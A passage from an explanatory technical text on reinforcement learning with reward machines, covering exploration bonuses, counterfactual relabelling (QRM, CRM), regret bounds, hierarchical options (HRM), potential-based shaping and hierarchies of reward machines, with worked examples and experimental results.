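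Malegaonkar and colleagues trained each network without a bonus and with each of two exploration bonuses, which add reward for novelty within an episode. E3B adds reward at every step, according to how much the current observation differs from earlier ones. NovelD adds reward mainly on first visits. All the networks used the same learning algorithm and, within each environment, the same settings. They ran each combination with ten random seeds, for 1,800 runs in total.

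The three environments differ in how the agent gets the information it has to remember:

- In MysteryPath, an invisible path leads to a visible goal. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, so it has to find the path by trial and error and remember it.
- In MemoryS13, the agent has to look at an object near the start, walk down a corridor and choose the matching object at a junction. Guessing succeeds half the time.
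- In TinyReproduce, the agent sees ten symbols one after another, whatever it does, and then has to repeat them in reverse order.

The table gives success rates without a bonus and with E3B, for rewards that arrive only at the end of the task.

| Network | MysteryPath | MemoryS13 | TinyReproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.50 → 0.92 | 0.90 → 0.90 |
| LSTM | 0.14 → 0.17 | 0.50 → 0.98 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
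| RetNet | 0.16 → 0.56 | 0.49 → 0.91 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 → 0.63 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.33 → 0.31 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 → 0.34 | 0.86 → 0.76 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| No memory | 0.06 → 0.00 | 0.35 → 0.50 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

On MysteryPath, the bonus widened the gap between the networks. On MemoryS13, it helped the networks that had been guessing and did little for those that had already learned the task. On TinyReproduce, it made almost no difference. Results with NovelD followed the same pattern on all three tasks. The network without memory did worse on MysteryPath with a bonus because it explored more but could not remember what it found.

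Malegaonkar and colleagues then changed only the MysteryPath reward. When they gave a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, RetNet reached 0.75 without a bonus, and adding E3B reduced this to 0.61. When they instead gave small rewards for stepping on familiar tiles, the five networks with memory fell to between 0.02 and 0.07, and E3B brought RetNet and GatedDeltaNet back to 0.55 and 0.62. So a frequent reward replaced the bonus only when it rewarded the progress that the agent had to remember.

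A penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path had the largest effect. A perfect agent never leaves the path, so the penalty doesn't change the optimal policy, but without a bonus every network ended with a success rate of 0.00. The agents stayed on tiles they had learned were safe and never reached the goal to receive the reward of 1. Both bonuses fixed this, although NovelD's bonus averaged only about 0.3 times the penalty per step.

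Malegaonkar and colleagues ask which machines give the same expected return as the environment under every policy, and whether all of them are perfect. For MysteryPath, a machine with one state is enough. It gives a reward of 1 at the goal and ignores the path, so the reward never trains the memory directly. For TinyReproduce, every such machine must store the whole sequence, which has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities if there are four symbols.

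MemoryS13 falls in between. In a simplified version, every such machine has to store which object the agent saw, but looking at the object earns nothing at that moment. The agent has four possible first moves, and only one leads to the object. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that follows immediate rewards picks its first move at random and has an expected return of 0.54, while looking first gives 0.81. On this account, the bonus gives the agent the reason to look that it was missing.

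The explanation is less rigorous than the experiments. The classification applies to simplified versions of the tasks, and the full MemoryS13 belongs in the same class as MysteryPath because its corridor cells look alike. A theorem explains the lack of an effect on TinyReproduce only when the agent earns a reward for each correct symbol. The version in the table gives the reward at the end, so the theorem does not apply. A simpler explanation for both versions is that the agent's actions cannot change which symbols it sees.

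The study also tested whether a bonus improves what a network remembers, using classifiers to predict the relevant fact, such as whether a tile lies on the path, from the network's internal state. For GatedDeltaNet on MysteryPath, success rose from 0.17 to about 0.62 with E3B, while the classifier's score, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose by only 0.016. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonus changes what the agent does and not how well it remembers. This evidence is weak because there were only two seeds per combination. The MemoryS13 evidence is even weaker, because the classifier identified the object almost perfectly from untrained networks.

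## Sharing each experience across all machine states

Ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP updates one table entry per step, the entry for the current environment state, machine state and action. Suppose an agent on the coffee errand enters the office before it has any coffee. Q-learning updates the entry for taking that step without coffee, which earned no reward. It leaves the entry for taking the same step with coffee unchanged, even though the machine specifies a reward of 1 for delivering coffee there. The agent has to reach the office again, carrying coffee, to update that entry.

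An agent with access to the machine can avoid the second search, because it can use the machine to compute what reward the same step would have earned in every other machine state.

### One Q-function for each machine state

Toro Icarte and colleagues built their 2018 algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), on this idea. QRM keeps a separate Q-function qᵤ(s, a) for each machine state u, and the agent chooses its actions with the one for the current machine state. After a step from s to s′, QRM updates all of them. For each u it looks up the next machine state v = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) and applies

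qᵤ(s, a) ← qᵤ(s, a) + α · [ δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) + γ · max qᵥ(s′, a′) − qᵤ(s, a) ]

The maximum uses the Q-function of v, because the agent would be in v when it chose its next action. This passes value from each stage of a task to the stage before it. If v is terminal, the target is just the reward.

The agent can also learn several tasks from the same step. For the three office machines of the 2018 paper (coffee, the patrol, and coffee and mail), QRM keeps 13 Q-functions and changes task after each episode. An agent that happens to enter the office while on patrol makes no progress on the patrol, but the step improves its estimates for both delivery tasks. LPOPL, an earlier algorithm from the same group for tasks written in LTL, also trained subtasks in parallel this way.

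### Relabelling a transition

In the 2022 version, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), Toro Icarte and colleagues went back to a single Q-function q(s, u, a) and changed the data instead. After each step, CRM gives the learner one experience for every non-terminal machine state ū:

{ ⟨s, ū, a, δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′), s′, δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′))⟩ : ū in U }

Each experience consists of the environment state s, the machine state, the action a, the reward, the next environment state s′ and the next machine state. One of these experiences actually happened, and the others are counterfactual versions that keep s, a and s′ but replace the machine states and the reward. Adding them takes two extra lines in the Q-learning pseudocode.

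When the agent in the office gridworld steps down from (4, 5) into the office at (4, 4) without coffee, the labelling function returns {office}. The 2022 coffee machine has two non-terminal states, so CRM produces two experiences from this step.

| Machine state before the step | Reward | Machine state after | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no coffee | 0 | u₀ | observed |
| u₁: has coffee | 1 | terminal (delivered) | relabelled |

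With a table of zeros, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the two updates are

q((4, 5), u₀, down) ← 0 + 0.5 · [ 0 + 0.9 · 0 − 0 ] = 0

q((4, 5), u₁, down) ← 0 + 0.5 · [ 1 − 0 ] = 0.5

Plain Q-learning makes only the first update. Suppose the agent, still without coffee, later steps down from (4, 6) to (4, 5). No event occurs, so the relabelled experience for u₁ has the target 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45. This raises q((4, 6), u₁, down) to 0.225. The table now contains a route from (4, 6) to the office for an agent with coffee, although the agent has never had any. When it first reaches the coffee machine at (3, 6), it can join that route by stepping back to (4, 6).

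### Why the relabelling is legitimate

Q-learning can treat the counterfactual experience for u₁ as real data, even though it never happened. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, and ū is any machine state.

1. The environment draws s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The machine state does not appear in this formula, so s′ would have had the same distribution if the machine had been in ū.
2. The labelling function depends only on s, a and s′, so the events would have been the same too.
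3. The machine's own rules turn ū and these events into a next state ū′ and a reward. This involves no chance, and the agent knows the rules.
4. The pair ⟨s′, ū′⟩ therefore has exactly the probability p′(⟨s′, ū′⟩ | ⟨s, ū⟩, a) that the product MDP assigns to it.

Averaged over s′, the target of the update for ū is

Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′) + γ · max q(s′, ū′, a′) ],

which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for the pair ⟨s, ū⟩. Q-learning needs nothing more from a sample. Since it is off-policy, it does not matter that the agent chose a with a different machine state in mind.

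The convergence proof of Watkins and Dayan therefore applies directly. Toro Icarte and colleagues state as a theorem that CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. The 2018 theorem for QRM guarantees an optimal policy for each task in a list of tasks in the same environment, as the number and length of the episodes go to infinity. The tabular versions of the two algorithms are identical, because splitting CRM's table by machine state gives QRM's Q-functions.

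The relabelled experiences from one step all share the same s′. If the agent slips and lands in an unlikely cell, the entries for every machine state move in the same wrong direction. These errors still average out over many steps, but ten relabelled copies of one step carry less information about the environment than ten separate steps.

The argument depends on the first step, which fails if the agent's movement depends on something the environment state leaves out. Suppose a door opens only for an agent with a key, and the machine remembers whether the agent has the key, but the environment state is only the agent's position. An agent that walks through the door with the key would also store an experience of walking through it without the key, and would wrongly learn that this is possible. The definition of an MDP excludes this case, and a designer can satisfy the definition by adding possession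 of the key to the environment state. In the office, coffee does not cause this problem because it does not affect how the agent moves.

### One network or several

QRM and CRM differ when neural networks replace the table. QRM trains a separate network for each machine state, while CRM trains one network that takes the machine state as an additional input. With neural networks, neither algorithm is guaranteed to converge.

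CRM is much easier to implement. Deep Q-networks store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so CRM only has to add the relabelled transitions to the buffer. CRM also works with other off-policy methods, including deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which handles continuous actions such as the force on a joint. Toro Icarte and colleagues did not see how to combine QRM with DDPG. A learner that can train only on actions chosen by its current policy cannot use the relabelled transitions directly, because the policy might have acted differently in the other machine state.

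How well CRM works also depends on the learner. Sun and Lespérance (2023), in *Exploiting Reward Machines with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Domains*, combined CRM with three off-policy methods for continuous actions. Soft actor-critic learned better policies faster, while DDPG was slower and achieved lower rewards but was more stable. TD3 generally did worse than both.

In the 2022 experiments the two algorithms performed about equally well, but CRM needed a bigger network. QRM used a separate network for each machine state, with six hidden layers of 64 units, while CRM used one network for all the states, with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. Each QRM network therefore had about 20,000 connections between its hidden layers, and the CRM network had about 2.1 million. A network that represents every stage of a task plausibly needs more capacity than a network for one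 stage, but the paper leaves this trade-off to future work.

### The 2022 experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared CRM with a baseline that learns on the product MDP without relabelling. They also tested options and reward shaping, which the next section covers. They measured average reward per step, scaled so that the best policy scores about 1. The 2018 paper used discounted return instead, which exaggerates the effect of small detours. If the best policy takes 100 steps and another takes 104, the second scores 0.66 on discounted return with γ = 0.9 but 0.96 on average reward per step.

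**Office gridworld.** The agent cycled through the four office tasks, one per episode. All methods used tabular Q-learning with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, a 10% chance of a random action, and initial values of 2, set higher than the reward for a delivery to encourage exploration. Over 60 independent runs, the median CRM agent quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally and far outperformed the baseline. In 60 more runs with only the hardest task, coffee and mail, CRM still outperformed the baseline, but by less. With only one task, each step can help the agent learn other stages of that task but not other tasks.

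The Minecraft-like gridworld, which Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2017, contains raw materials and places to use them. Its ten tasks range from making a plank (get wood, use the toolshed) to getting a gem, which takes five steps. Andreas and colleagues had specified each task as a fixed sequence of subgoals. Toro Icarte and colleagues removed the orderings that did not matter, so that an agent building a bridge can fetch the iron or the wood first. They ran six trials on each of ten random maps. They call plain Q-learning "hopeless" in this world, and CRM's lead over the baseline was much larger than in the office because the tasks are longer and the agent rarely reaches a reward by accident.

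**Water world.** Coloured balls move around a box at constant speed and bounce off its walls. The agent is a white ball that can accelerate in any of four directions. Positions and velocities are real numbers, so learning a table of values is impractical, and all methods used Double DQN, a refinement of deep Q-networks that reduces overestimation of values. An event occurs when the agent touches a ball of a particular colour. The ten tasks include touching red and then green, completing up to three such pairs in any order, and touching red, green and blue in strict order, where touching any other colour on the way means failure. The experiments used ten random maps with two trials each. CRM did best on the ten tasks together, and it also found better policies when the agent trained only on the strict red-green-blue task.

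The neural-network comparison counts steps in the environment, which favours CRM. At each update, the baseline trained on 32 transitions from its buffer, while CRM trained on 32 for every machine state, so CRM did more computation per step as well as using relabelled data. Counting environment steps is appropriate for a robot or a slow simulator, where those steps are the main limit on learning, but it may not be for a fast simulator.

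### The cost in computing time

At every step, tabular CRM makes one update per machine state, while the baseline makes only one update. When there are several tasks, CRM updates every machine state of every task. The table shows the paper's average running times. The machine-state counts exclude terminal states and follow from the task descriptions.

| Experiment | Machine states | Baseline | CRM | Slowdown |
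|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 4 | 2.5 s | 11.9 s | 4.8× |
| Office, four tasks | 12 | 2.9 s | 32.1 s | 11× |
| Minecraft-like, one task | at most 7 | 0.9 min | 6.3 min | 7× |
| Minecraft-like, ten tasks | about 42 | 1.3 min | 49.2 min | 38× |
| Water world, one task | 3 | 3.1 h | 3.4 h | 1.1× |
| Water world, ten tasks | about 77 | 3.1 h | 23.4 h | 7.5× |

In the two gridworlds, which ran on a single processor core, the slowdown was close to the number of machine states. In the water world, a graphics processor computed the larger batches in parallel, which avoided most of the slowdown. A machine for ten items in any order has 1,024 states, so each step of a tabular learner would take about a thousand times as much computation.

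### What knowing the machine is worth

The experiments show that sharing helps on particular tasks. *Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) studies how much it can help in general. The agent acts forever, as on the patrol, and tries to maximize its long-run average reward per step, whose highest achievable value is g*. Its regret after T steps is T · g* minus the reward it has collected. The paper assumes that the agent knows the machine but not the environment's transition probabilities, and that it can get from any pair of environment and machine state to any other.

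Their algorithms adapt UCRL2, a standard method for ordinary MDPs. For each environment state and action, the agent counts which states have followed and uses the counts to estimate a range of plausible transition probabilities. It then follows the policy that would earn the most reward if the true probabilities were the most favourable ones in that range. If they are less favourable, the transitions it observes while following the policy narrow the range. Because the counts ignore the machine state, each transition improves the estimates used in every machine state, as with relabelling, but without copying any transitions.

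As before, let O, A and Q be the numbers of environment states, actions and machine states, and let D be the diameter of the product MDP, the expected number of steps between the two pairs that are furthest apart. For large T, and without logarithmic factors, the regret guarantees are

- D · √(QOAT) for UCRL2 on the product MDP, and
- √(cAT) + D · √T for the version that uses the machine.

Since c is at most O · D², the second guarantee is smaller by a factor of about √Q even in the worst case. The guarantee can be much smaller than that, because c depends on a local version of the diameter. The machine can move from any pair to only a few states in one step, and c depends only on the distances between pairs with those machine states.

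An extended version of the paper, *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, gives an example with two cells. At each step the agent moves to cell 1 with probability d and to cell 0 otherwise, regardless of its action. The machine's Q states are arranged in a ring, and in cell 1 the agent can move the machine one state in either direction. With d = 0.1 and Q = 100, reaching the opposite side of the ring takes 50 moves and about 501 steps, so D ≈ 501. The local diameters are only about 21 in cell 1 and 10 in cell 0.

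Bourel and colleagues put the total gain at between √Q and Q^1.5. The term D · √T still contains the full diameter and limits the gain to about √(QOA), so the gain can reach Q^1.5 only in a large environment, where O · A is at least Q². In the office, with 108 cells and four actions, machines with up to about 20 states meet this condition. In the ring example, with two cells, two actions and 100 machine states, the guarantee improves by a factor of about 20, far below 100^1.5 = 1,000.

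These results compare upper bounds, so they do not prove that UCRL2's regret must be as large as its bound allows. Bourel and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, every algorithm has regret of at least order √(DOAT), even if it knows the machine. Their own upper bound is larger than this by a factor of about √D. Q does not appear in the lower bound, but D is at least six times Q in the examples used to prove it, so longer tasks still lead to more regret.

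For tasks with episodes of H steps, the corresponding gap has closed. The 2023 algorithms give a bound of order H · √(OAT). For large T, Lin and Zhang's bound of √(HOAT) matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. With episodes of 100 steps, it is ten times lower than the 2023 bound.

The extended version also drops the assumption that the agent knows the machine. The agent sees the machine state but has to learn how events change it, and the machine may move at random. In the paper's example, a robot carries laundry to a washing machine that starts with probability 0.95 if the robot has an access card and 0.01 if it doesn't. An agent that does not know the rules cannot relabel, because it cannot tell what another machine state would have done. It can still keep separate counts for the environment and the machine, and the regret bound becomes

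D · √((O²A + Q²E) · T),

where E is the largest number of relevant sets of events in any machine state. The term Q²E is the price of learning the machine. For the office, O²A is 46,656. The patrol machine, with four states and about two relevant events in each, adds only about 32, so knowing it in advance makes almost no difference to the bound. The machine for ten items in any order adds over ten million, which makes the bound about 15 times larger.

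A 2025 paper, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, compared these kinds of knowledge in experiments. It builds on R-Max, an algorithm that assumes every action leads to the highest possible reward until the agent has tried it a set number of times. On the product MDP, R-Max needs that many tries for each combination of environment state, machine state and action. The paper's algorithm, QR-Max, needs them only for each combination of environment state and action, plus one observation of each combination of machine state and next environment state to learn a deterministic machine. The experiments set the number of tries to 39. With the ten-item machine in the office, R-Max would need about 17 million observations and QR-Max about 127,000. QR-Max has a guarantee that, with high probability, the number of steps on which its policy is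 far from optimal grows only polynomially with these counts.

QR-Max receives the machine state but not the machine itself. A variant, QR-MaxRM, receives both and also uses counterfactual experiences. The table gives the number of training steps, averaged over ten runs, until a statistical test could no longer distinguish the learned policy from an optimal one.

| Task | QR-MaxRM | QR-Max | R-Max on the product | QRM |
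|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 grid: letter, coffee, then office | 4,150 | 14,483 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
| 12 × 9 office with a penalty of 100 for decorations | 3,125 | 24,222 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| 15 × 15 maze with two coffee machines | 5,630 | 20,150 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

Sharing the environment model across machine states made QR-Max 3 to 11 times faster than R-Max, and knowing the machine made it another 3 to 8 times faster. But R-Max, which doesn't share experience, needed fewer steps than QRM, which does, on two of the three tasks, so how an agent explores can matter more than whether it shares experience.

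The maze shows this most clearly. Delivering coffee from the nearer coffee machine earns a reward of 1, and delivering better coffee from one further away earns 1,000. QRM settled on the nearer one for millions of steps. It passes every reward it finds to all the machine states, but nothing directs it toward cells it has not seen, whereas R-Max treats unfamiliar cells as valuable. The size of the gap also depends on settings such as QRM's learning rate and initial values, which the paper describes as harder to tune than the number of tries in QR-Max. All three grids are also small enough for an algorithm to replan over the whole table each time it learns something new.

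### Relabelling goals in hindsight

In 2017, Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced hindsight experience replay, a well-known earlier method of this kind for deep reinforcement learning agents that have to reach a given goal state. If the agent aims for cell X but ends up in cell Y, the method stores the run a second time as if Y had been the goal, so the failed run also provides an example of success.

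Toro Icarte and colleagues compare reward machines with the goal states used in hindsight replay. A reward machine can express a condition on the route, such as touching red, green and blue balls in strict order, or a loop such as the patrol, and a goal state cannot. However, an agent trained with hindsight replay can learn to reach goals that it never saw in training. In 2022, they did not know how to get a policy that generalises to new reward machines in the same way.

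Hindsight replay also differs from CRM in how it chooses labels, usually taking its new goals from states the run reached. If an action leads to Y only one time in ten, the runs relabelled with goal Y include the times it did and leave out many of the times it didn't, so the agent can overestimate the action. CRM relabels each transition with every machine state, whatever the outcome, so both kinds of outcome enter the table in their true proportions.

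### When sharing yields little

Relabelling changes what the agent learns from a step, but it doesn't take the agent anywhere new. If the machine has only one state, there is nothing to share. Sharing is also wasted if the stages of a task take place in different parts of the environment. Suppose the coffee is downstairs, the office is upstairs, and a one-way lift connects them. Upstairs, CRM still makes updates for the machine state in which the agent has no coffee, although the agent will never be there without it.

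The order in which the agent encounters events also matters. On the patrol, an agent can wander into D before it has visited A, B or C, and the relabelled experience for the last machine state then contains the reward of 1. If the letters instead lie along a corridor, with the agent starting at one end and a reward only for reaching the last letter, the agent must first pass all the others in order. The machine is then already in its last state when the agent arrives, so the counterfactual experiences contain no reward that the agent has not already earned. Toro Icarte and colleagues built such a task for a simulated running robot, and agents trained with CRM reached the end in only some runs.

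## Splitting the task along the machine's edges

CRM struggled on the running robot's chain of letters, a task Toro Icarte and colleagues had designed to suit another of their methods, hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM). HRM turns each edge of the machine into a small task with its own reward for finishing, and trains a second policy to choose among the edges.

### One option per edge

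HRM uses options, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999. An option is a sub-policy with a set of states where it may start and a rule for when it stops. HRM creates one option for every edge from a machine state u to a machine state v. The option can start in any environment state while the machine is in u, and it stops as soon as the machine leaves u or the run ends. The machine stays in u while the option runs, so the option's policy needs to see only the environment state.

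The machine for coffee and mail has nine options, counting those for staying in the same machine state:

| Machine state | Options |
|---|---|
| u₀: nothing yet | get coffee (to u₁), get mail (to u₂), stay in u₀ |
| u₁: has coffee | get mail (to u₃), stay in u₁ |
| u₂: has mail | get coffee (to u₃), stay in u₂ |
| u₃: has both | go to the office (to u₄), stay in u₃ |

The option for the edge from u to v learns from the machine's own reward plus an extra term:

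- a bonus r⁺ if the step moves the machine from u to v,
- a penalty r⁻ if the step moves the machine from u to some other state,
- nothing extra if the machine stays in u.

The "stay" options receive only the machine's reward. In the gridworld experiments the bonus was 1 and the penalty was 0, so an agent that set out for coffee but reached the mail first missed the bonus but was not penalized. HRM relabels each step for every option, as CRM does for every machine state, so each step gives one update per edge.

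The high-level policy has a separate Q-function, q(s, u, v), for choosing option v in environment state s and machine state u. HRM updates it only when an option ends. If the option took k steps, the target is the discounted reward collected during those steps plus γᵏ times the value of the best next option. In the corridor with five cells, an agent that starts in cell 3 makes two high-level decisions over six moves. The first option, "get coffee", takes two steps and earns no reward. The next option, "go to the office", is worth 0.729 from cell 1, so the target for "get coffee" is 0.9² × 0.729 = 0.590, which is also the value of the same situation in the product MDP.

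Toro Icarte and colleagues left out options that no good policy would use, such as staying put or breaking a decoration. Their 2018 paper had already compared against a hierarchical learner, but with hand-picked options. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attaches each option policy to the logical formula on the edge, so edges with the same formula can share one policy. In the coffee-and-mail machine, "get coffee" labels two edges, which HRM treats as two options.

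### The nearest coffee machine

Suppose the agent stands in a corridor with the office eight steps to its right. One coffee machine is two steps to its left, and another is three steps to its right, on the way to the office. The discount factor is 0.9 and the bonus is 1.

| Coffee machine | Steps to the coffee | Steps from there to the office | Total steps | Return of the coffee option | Return of the whole errand |
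|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 10 | 12 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Right | 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.81 | 0.48 |

The coffee option stops when the agent has coffee, so the walk to the office doesn't count towards the option's return, and the option learns to go left. A larger bonus would not help, because it multiplies both returns by the same factor. The high-level policy can't correct the mistake either, because both coffee machines take the reward machine to "has coffee" and so share one option, which goes left.

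HRM can therefore settle on a suboptimal policy even with exact tables and unlimited experience, because each part is optimal only for its own small task.

A designer could fix this example by giving the two coffee machines separate events and separate states in the reward machine. HRM would then have an option for each, and the high-level policy would compare 0.31 with 0.48 and go right. This fix works only if the designer can foresee which differences matter and list them.

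In the office, the Minecraft-like world and the water world, HRM beat the baseline. When the agent trained on several tasks, HRM learned faster than CRM at first, but CRM overtook it because HRM had converged to a suboptimal policy. HRM usually took more computing time than CRM, since a machine tends to have more edges than states. With ten tasks in the water world, HRM took 37 hours and CRM took 23.

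### Two tasks for a running robot

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner with six joints. At each step the agent chooses a force for every joint, and both states and actions are continuous. Toro Icarte and colleagues used DDPG to train every method on two HalfCheetah tasks, with 20 runs per task.

In the first task, the robot has 1,000 steps to run from A to B and back as often as it can. Each completed lap earns a reward of 1,000, and each step incurs a small penalty that grows with the square of the forces. The penalty depends on the action, so this is not a simple reward machine. By the end of training, CRM completed about nine laps per episode and HRM about six. DDPG without either method was no better than a random policy, even after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation. To earn its first lap reward, the robot must run to B and back, which random movements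 of its six joints are very unlikely to achieve.

HRM completed fewer laps than CRM because it lost time at the turns. Its options learned to reach the next letter as fast as possible, so the robot arrived at full speed and ran on for a few steps before it could stop and turn round. CRM learns the value of everything that comes afterwards, so it learned to brake before the letter. A short list of extra events would not fix HRM's problem, because arrival speed varies continuously.

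In the second task, the chain, the robot has to pass B, C, D and E on its way to F, and the machine has six states in a row. Only reaching F earns the 1,000. HRM did best, getting the robot to F in fewer than 90 steps. CRM needed about 120 steps in the runs where it succeeded.

| | Back and forth | Chain to F |
|---|---|---|
| Does relabelling produce new rewards? | Yes, when the robot reaches one end while heading for the other | No, the robot is always in the matching machine state |
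| Is rushing to the next letter a good plan? | No, the robot has to turn round there | Almost, the next letter is straight ahead |
| Better method | CRM | HRM |

HRM also had more to learn from on the chain, because the bonus gave it a signal at every letter. Toro Icarte and colleagues say they designed the second task to be ideal for HRM and difficult for CRM. The two results therefore illustrate when each method works, but are weak evidence of which would perform better on a typical task.

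### Paying for progress through the machine

The option bonuses change what each sub-policy optimises, and that is how HRM goes wrong. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of extra reward never changes which policies are optimal. It assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state, and replaces the reward with

r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials from the machine alone. They treat a simple reward machine as a tiny MDP in which the agent can make any set of events happen in one step, and solve it by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. For the coffee machine of 2022, in which delivering the coffee and breaking a decoration both end the run, the value of "has coffee" is v(u₁) = 1, because the office is one step away. The value of "no coffee yet" is v(u₀) = 0.9. Terminal states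 have the value 0. The potential is the negated value, Φ = −v, so the extra reward is v(u) − 0.9 · v(u′):

| Transition | Machine's reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in u₀ (no coffee) | 0 | 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Get coffee | 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Stay in u₁ (has coffee) | 0 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Deliver the coffee | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 |
| Break a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
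| Break a decoration with coffee | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |

The agent now gets a reward of 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration, which is what the designer wanted to prevent. The designer can't remove this reward by giving the bad ending its own potential, because the 1999 theorem requires all terminal states to have the same potential.

The payment is harmless to the optimal policy because the extra rewards cancel along a run. The potential added at the end of one step is subtracted at the start of the next, after discounting, and only −Φ(u₀) = 0.9 remains. Every run gains that amount, whatever happens in it:

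| Run | Original return | New rewards | New return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee on step 1, delivery on step 4 | 0.729 | 0, 0.1, 0.1, 2 | 1.629 |
| Coffee on step 1, decoration on step 3 | 0 | 0, 0.1, 1 | 0.9 |
| Decoration on step 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wander forever without coffee | 0 | 0.09 at every step | 0.9 |

Breaking a decoration is worth as much as wandering forever, and delivering the coffee is still better than both.

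Shaping improved both ordinary Q-learning and CRM in the two gridworlds. For a table, shaping is equivalent to changing the starting values, because subtracting v(u) from every entry of the shaped table turns each shaped update into an ordinary one. The experiments started all entries at 2, so on the coffee task a shaped learner behaves like an unshaped one that starts at 1.1 without coffee and at 1 with it. The true values are at most 0.9 and 1, so the shaped learner has much less overestimation to correct. With a table that started at 0, shaping would have been equivalent to starting at −0.9 and −1. Breaking a decoration, which ends the run with a reward of 0, would then have looked like the best move until the agent found a better one.

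HRM did worse with shaping for most settings, and Toro Icarte and colleagues are not certain why. One possible cause is that an option ends before the extra rewards have cancelled out. If the shaped reward replaces the machine's reward in the option's formula, an option that gets coffee on step k returns 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ instead of 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, and an option that never gets coffee returns 0.9 instead of 0. The advantage of getting the coffee shrinks to a tenth of what it was. This would fit their finding that shaping sometimes helped HRM slightly with a different bonus and different starting values.

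In the water world, shaping made every method worse. The shaping potentials depend only on the machine state, so an agent without coffee gets 0.09 for a step towards the coffee machine and 0.09 for a step away from it. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) likewise criticise this family of methods for providing no signal as long as the events themselves rarely occur.

### Machines that call other machines

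HRM has two levels, the options and the policy that chooses among them. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) allows any number of levels by letting an edge of one machine call another machine. In an example from a crafting game on a grid, the agent makes a book by getting paper and leather, in either order, and then visiting one more place. Paper and leather each take a sequence of two events. The book machine has edges that call the paper machine and the leather machine, which a designer can reuse in other tasks, as with the paper machine in the task of making a map.

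When a called machine reaches its accepting state, control returns to the machine that called it, which continues from the state at the end of the calling edge. A stack records which calls have not yet returned. If any machine reaches a rejecting state, for example because the agent stepped into lava, the whole task fails. Each call can also have a condition, which prevents two calls from starting at once when their first events happen together.

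No machine may call itself, directly or through others, so the stack has a bounded depth and the hierarchy has finitely many configurations. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every hierarchy has an equivalent single machine, so a hierarchy can't express any task that an ordinary reward machine can't. But it can be much smaller. Suppose a machine of height 1 waits for two events in a row, and each machine above it calls the one below twice in a row. Ten such machines have 30 states between them and specify a sequence of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 events, for which a single machine needs 1,025 states. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues show that when a hierarchy reuses its parts heavily, the equivalent single machine can be exponentially larger in the height of the hierarchy.

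The learning algorithm has an option for every edge in the hierarchy. If the edge is triggered by events, a neural network learns to make its formula true, and all machines with the same formula and condition share that network. If the edge calls a machine, the option chooses among that machine's edges, which may also be calls. Events determine the current position in the hierarchy, whichever option the agent chose. If the agent sets out to make paper but comes across the first ingredient for leather, it moves to the leather machine, and the algorithm interrupts the paper option and continues with the leather one.

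Learning all levels at once is unstable. A high-level choice can look bad just because the options below it don't work yet, so the algorithm trains the high-level choices only on options that reached their goal. As with HRM, the result is optimal in each part but not as a whole, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues left globally optimal policies to future work.

Using hand-written machines, they compared this learner on a hierarchy with two baselines, the same learner and CRM, both given the smallest equivalent single machine. The environments were grids of four rooms with lava in every room. On the simplest of three tasks, fetching a bucket of milk, the hierarchical learner converged about as fast on either kind of machine. It converged faster with the hierarchy on the other two, making a book with a quill and making a cake. Both versions used the same policies for single events, so the difference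 came from the calls between machines, which reward the agent for finishing an intermediate product. CRM was slower because it has no intermediate rewards. The hierarchy's advantage was smaller in grids without lava, in a small grid, and in the water world, where the agent touches balls easily.

Reuse also helped the agent explore. In the four rooms with lava, an agent that took random single actions needed 128 times as many episodes to collect successful examples of the milk task as one that ran options it had learned on simpler tasks. Without lava, options made less difference. A growing library also slows the algorithm down when it has to work out a new machine from examples. In the crafting game, it was five to seven times faster when given only the machines that the task used.

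### Splitting a team's task among its members

The same decomposition can split a task among agents. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) starts with one simple machine for the whole team and derives a smaller machine for each member.

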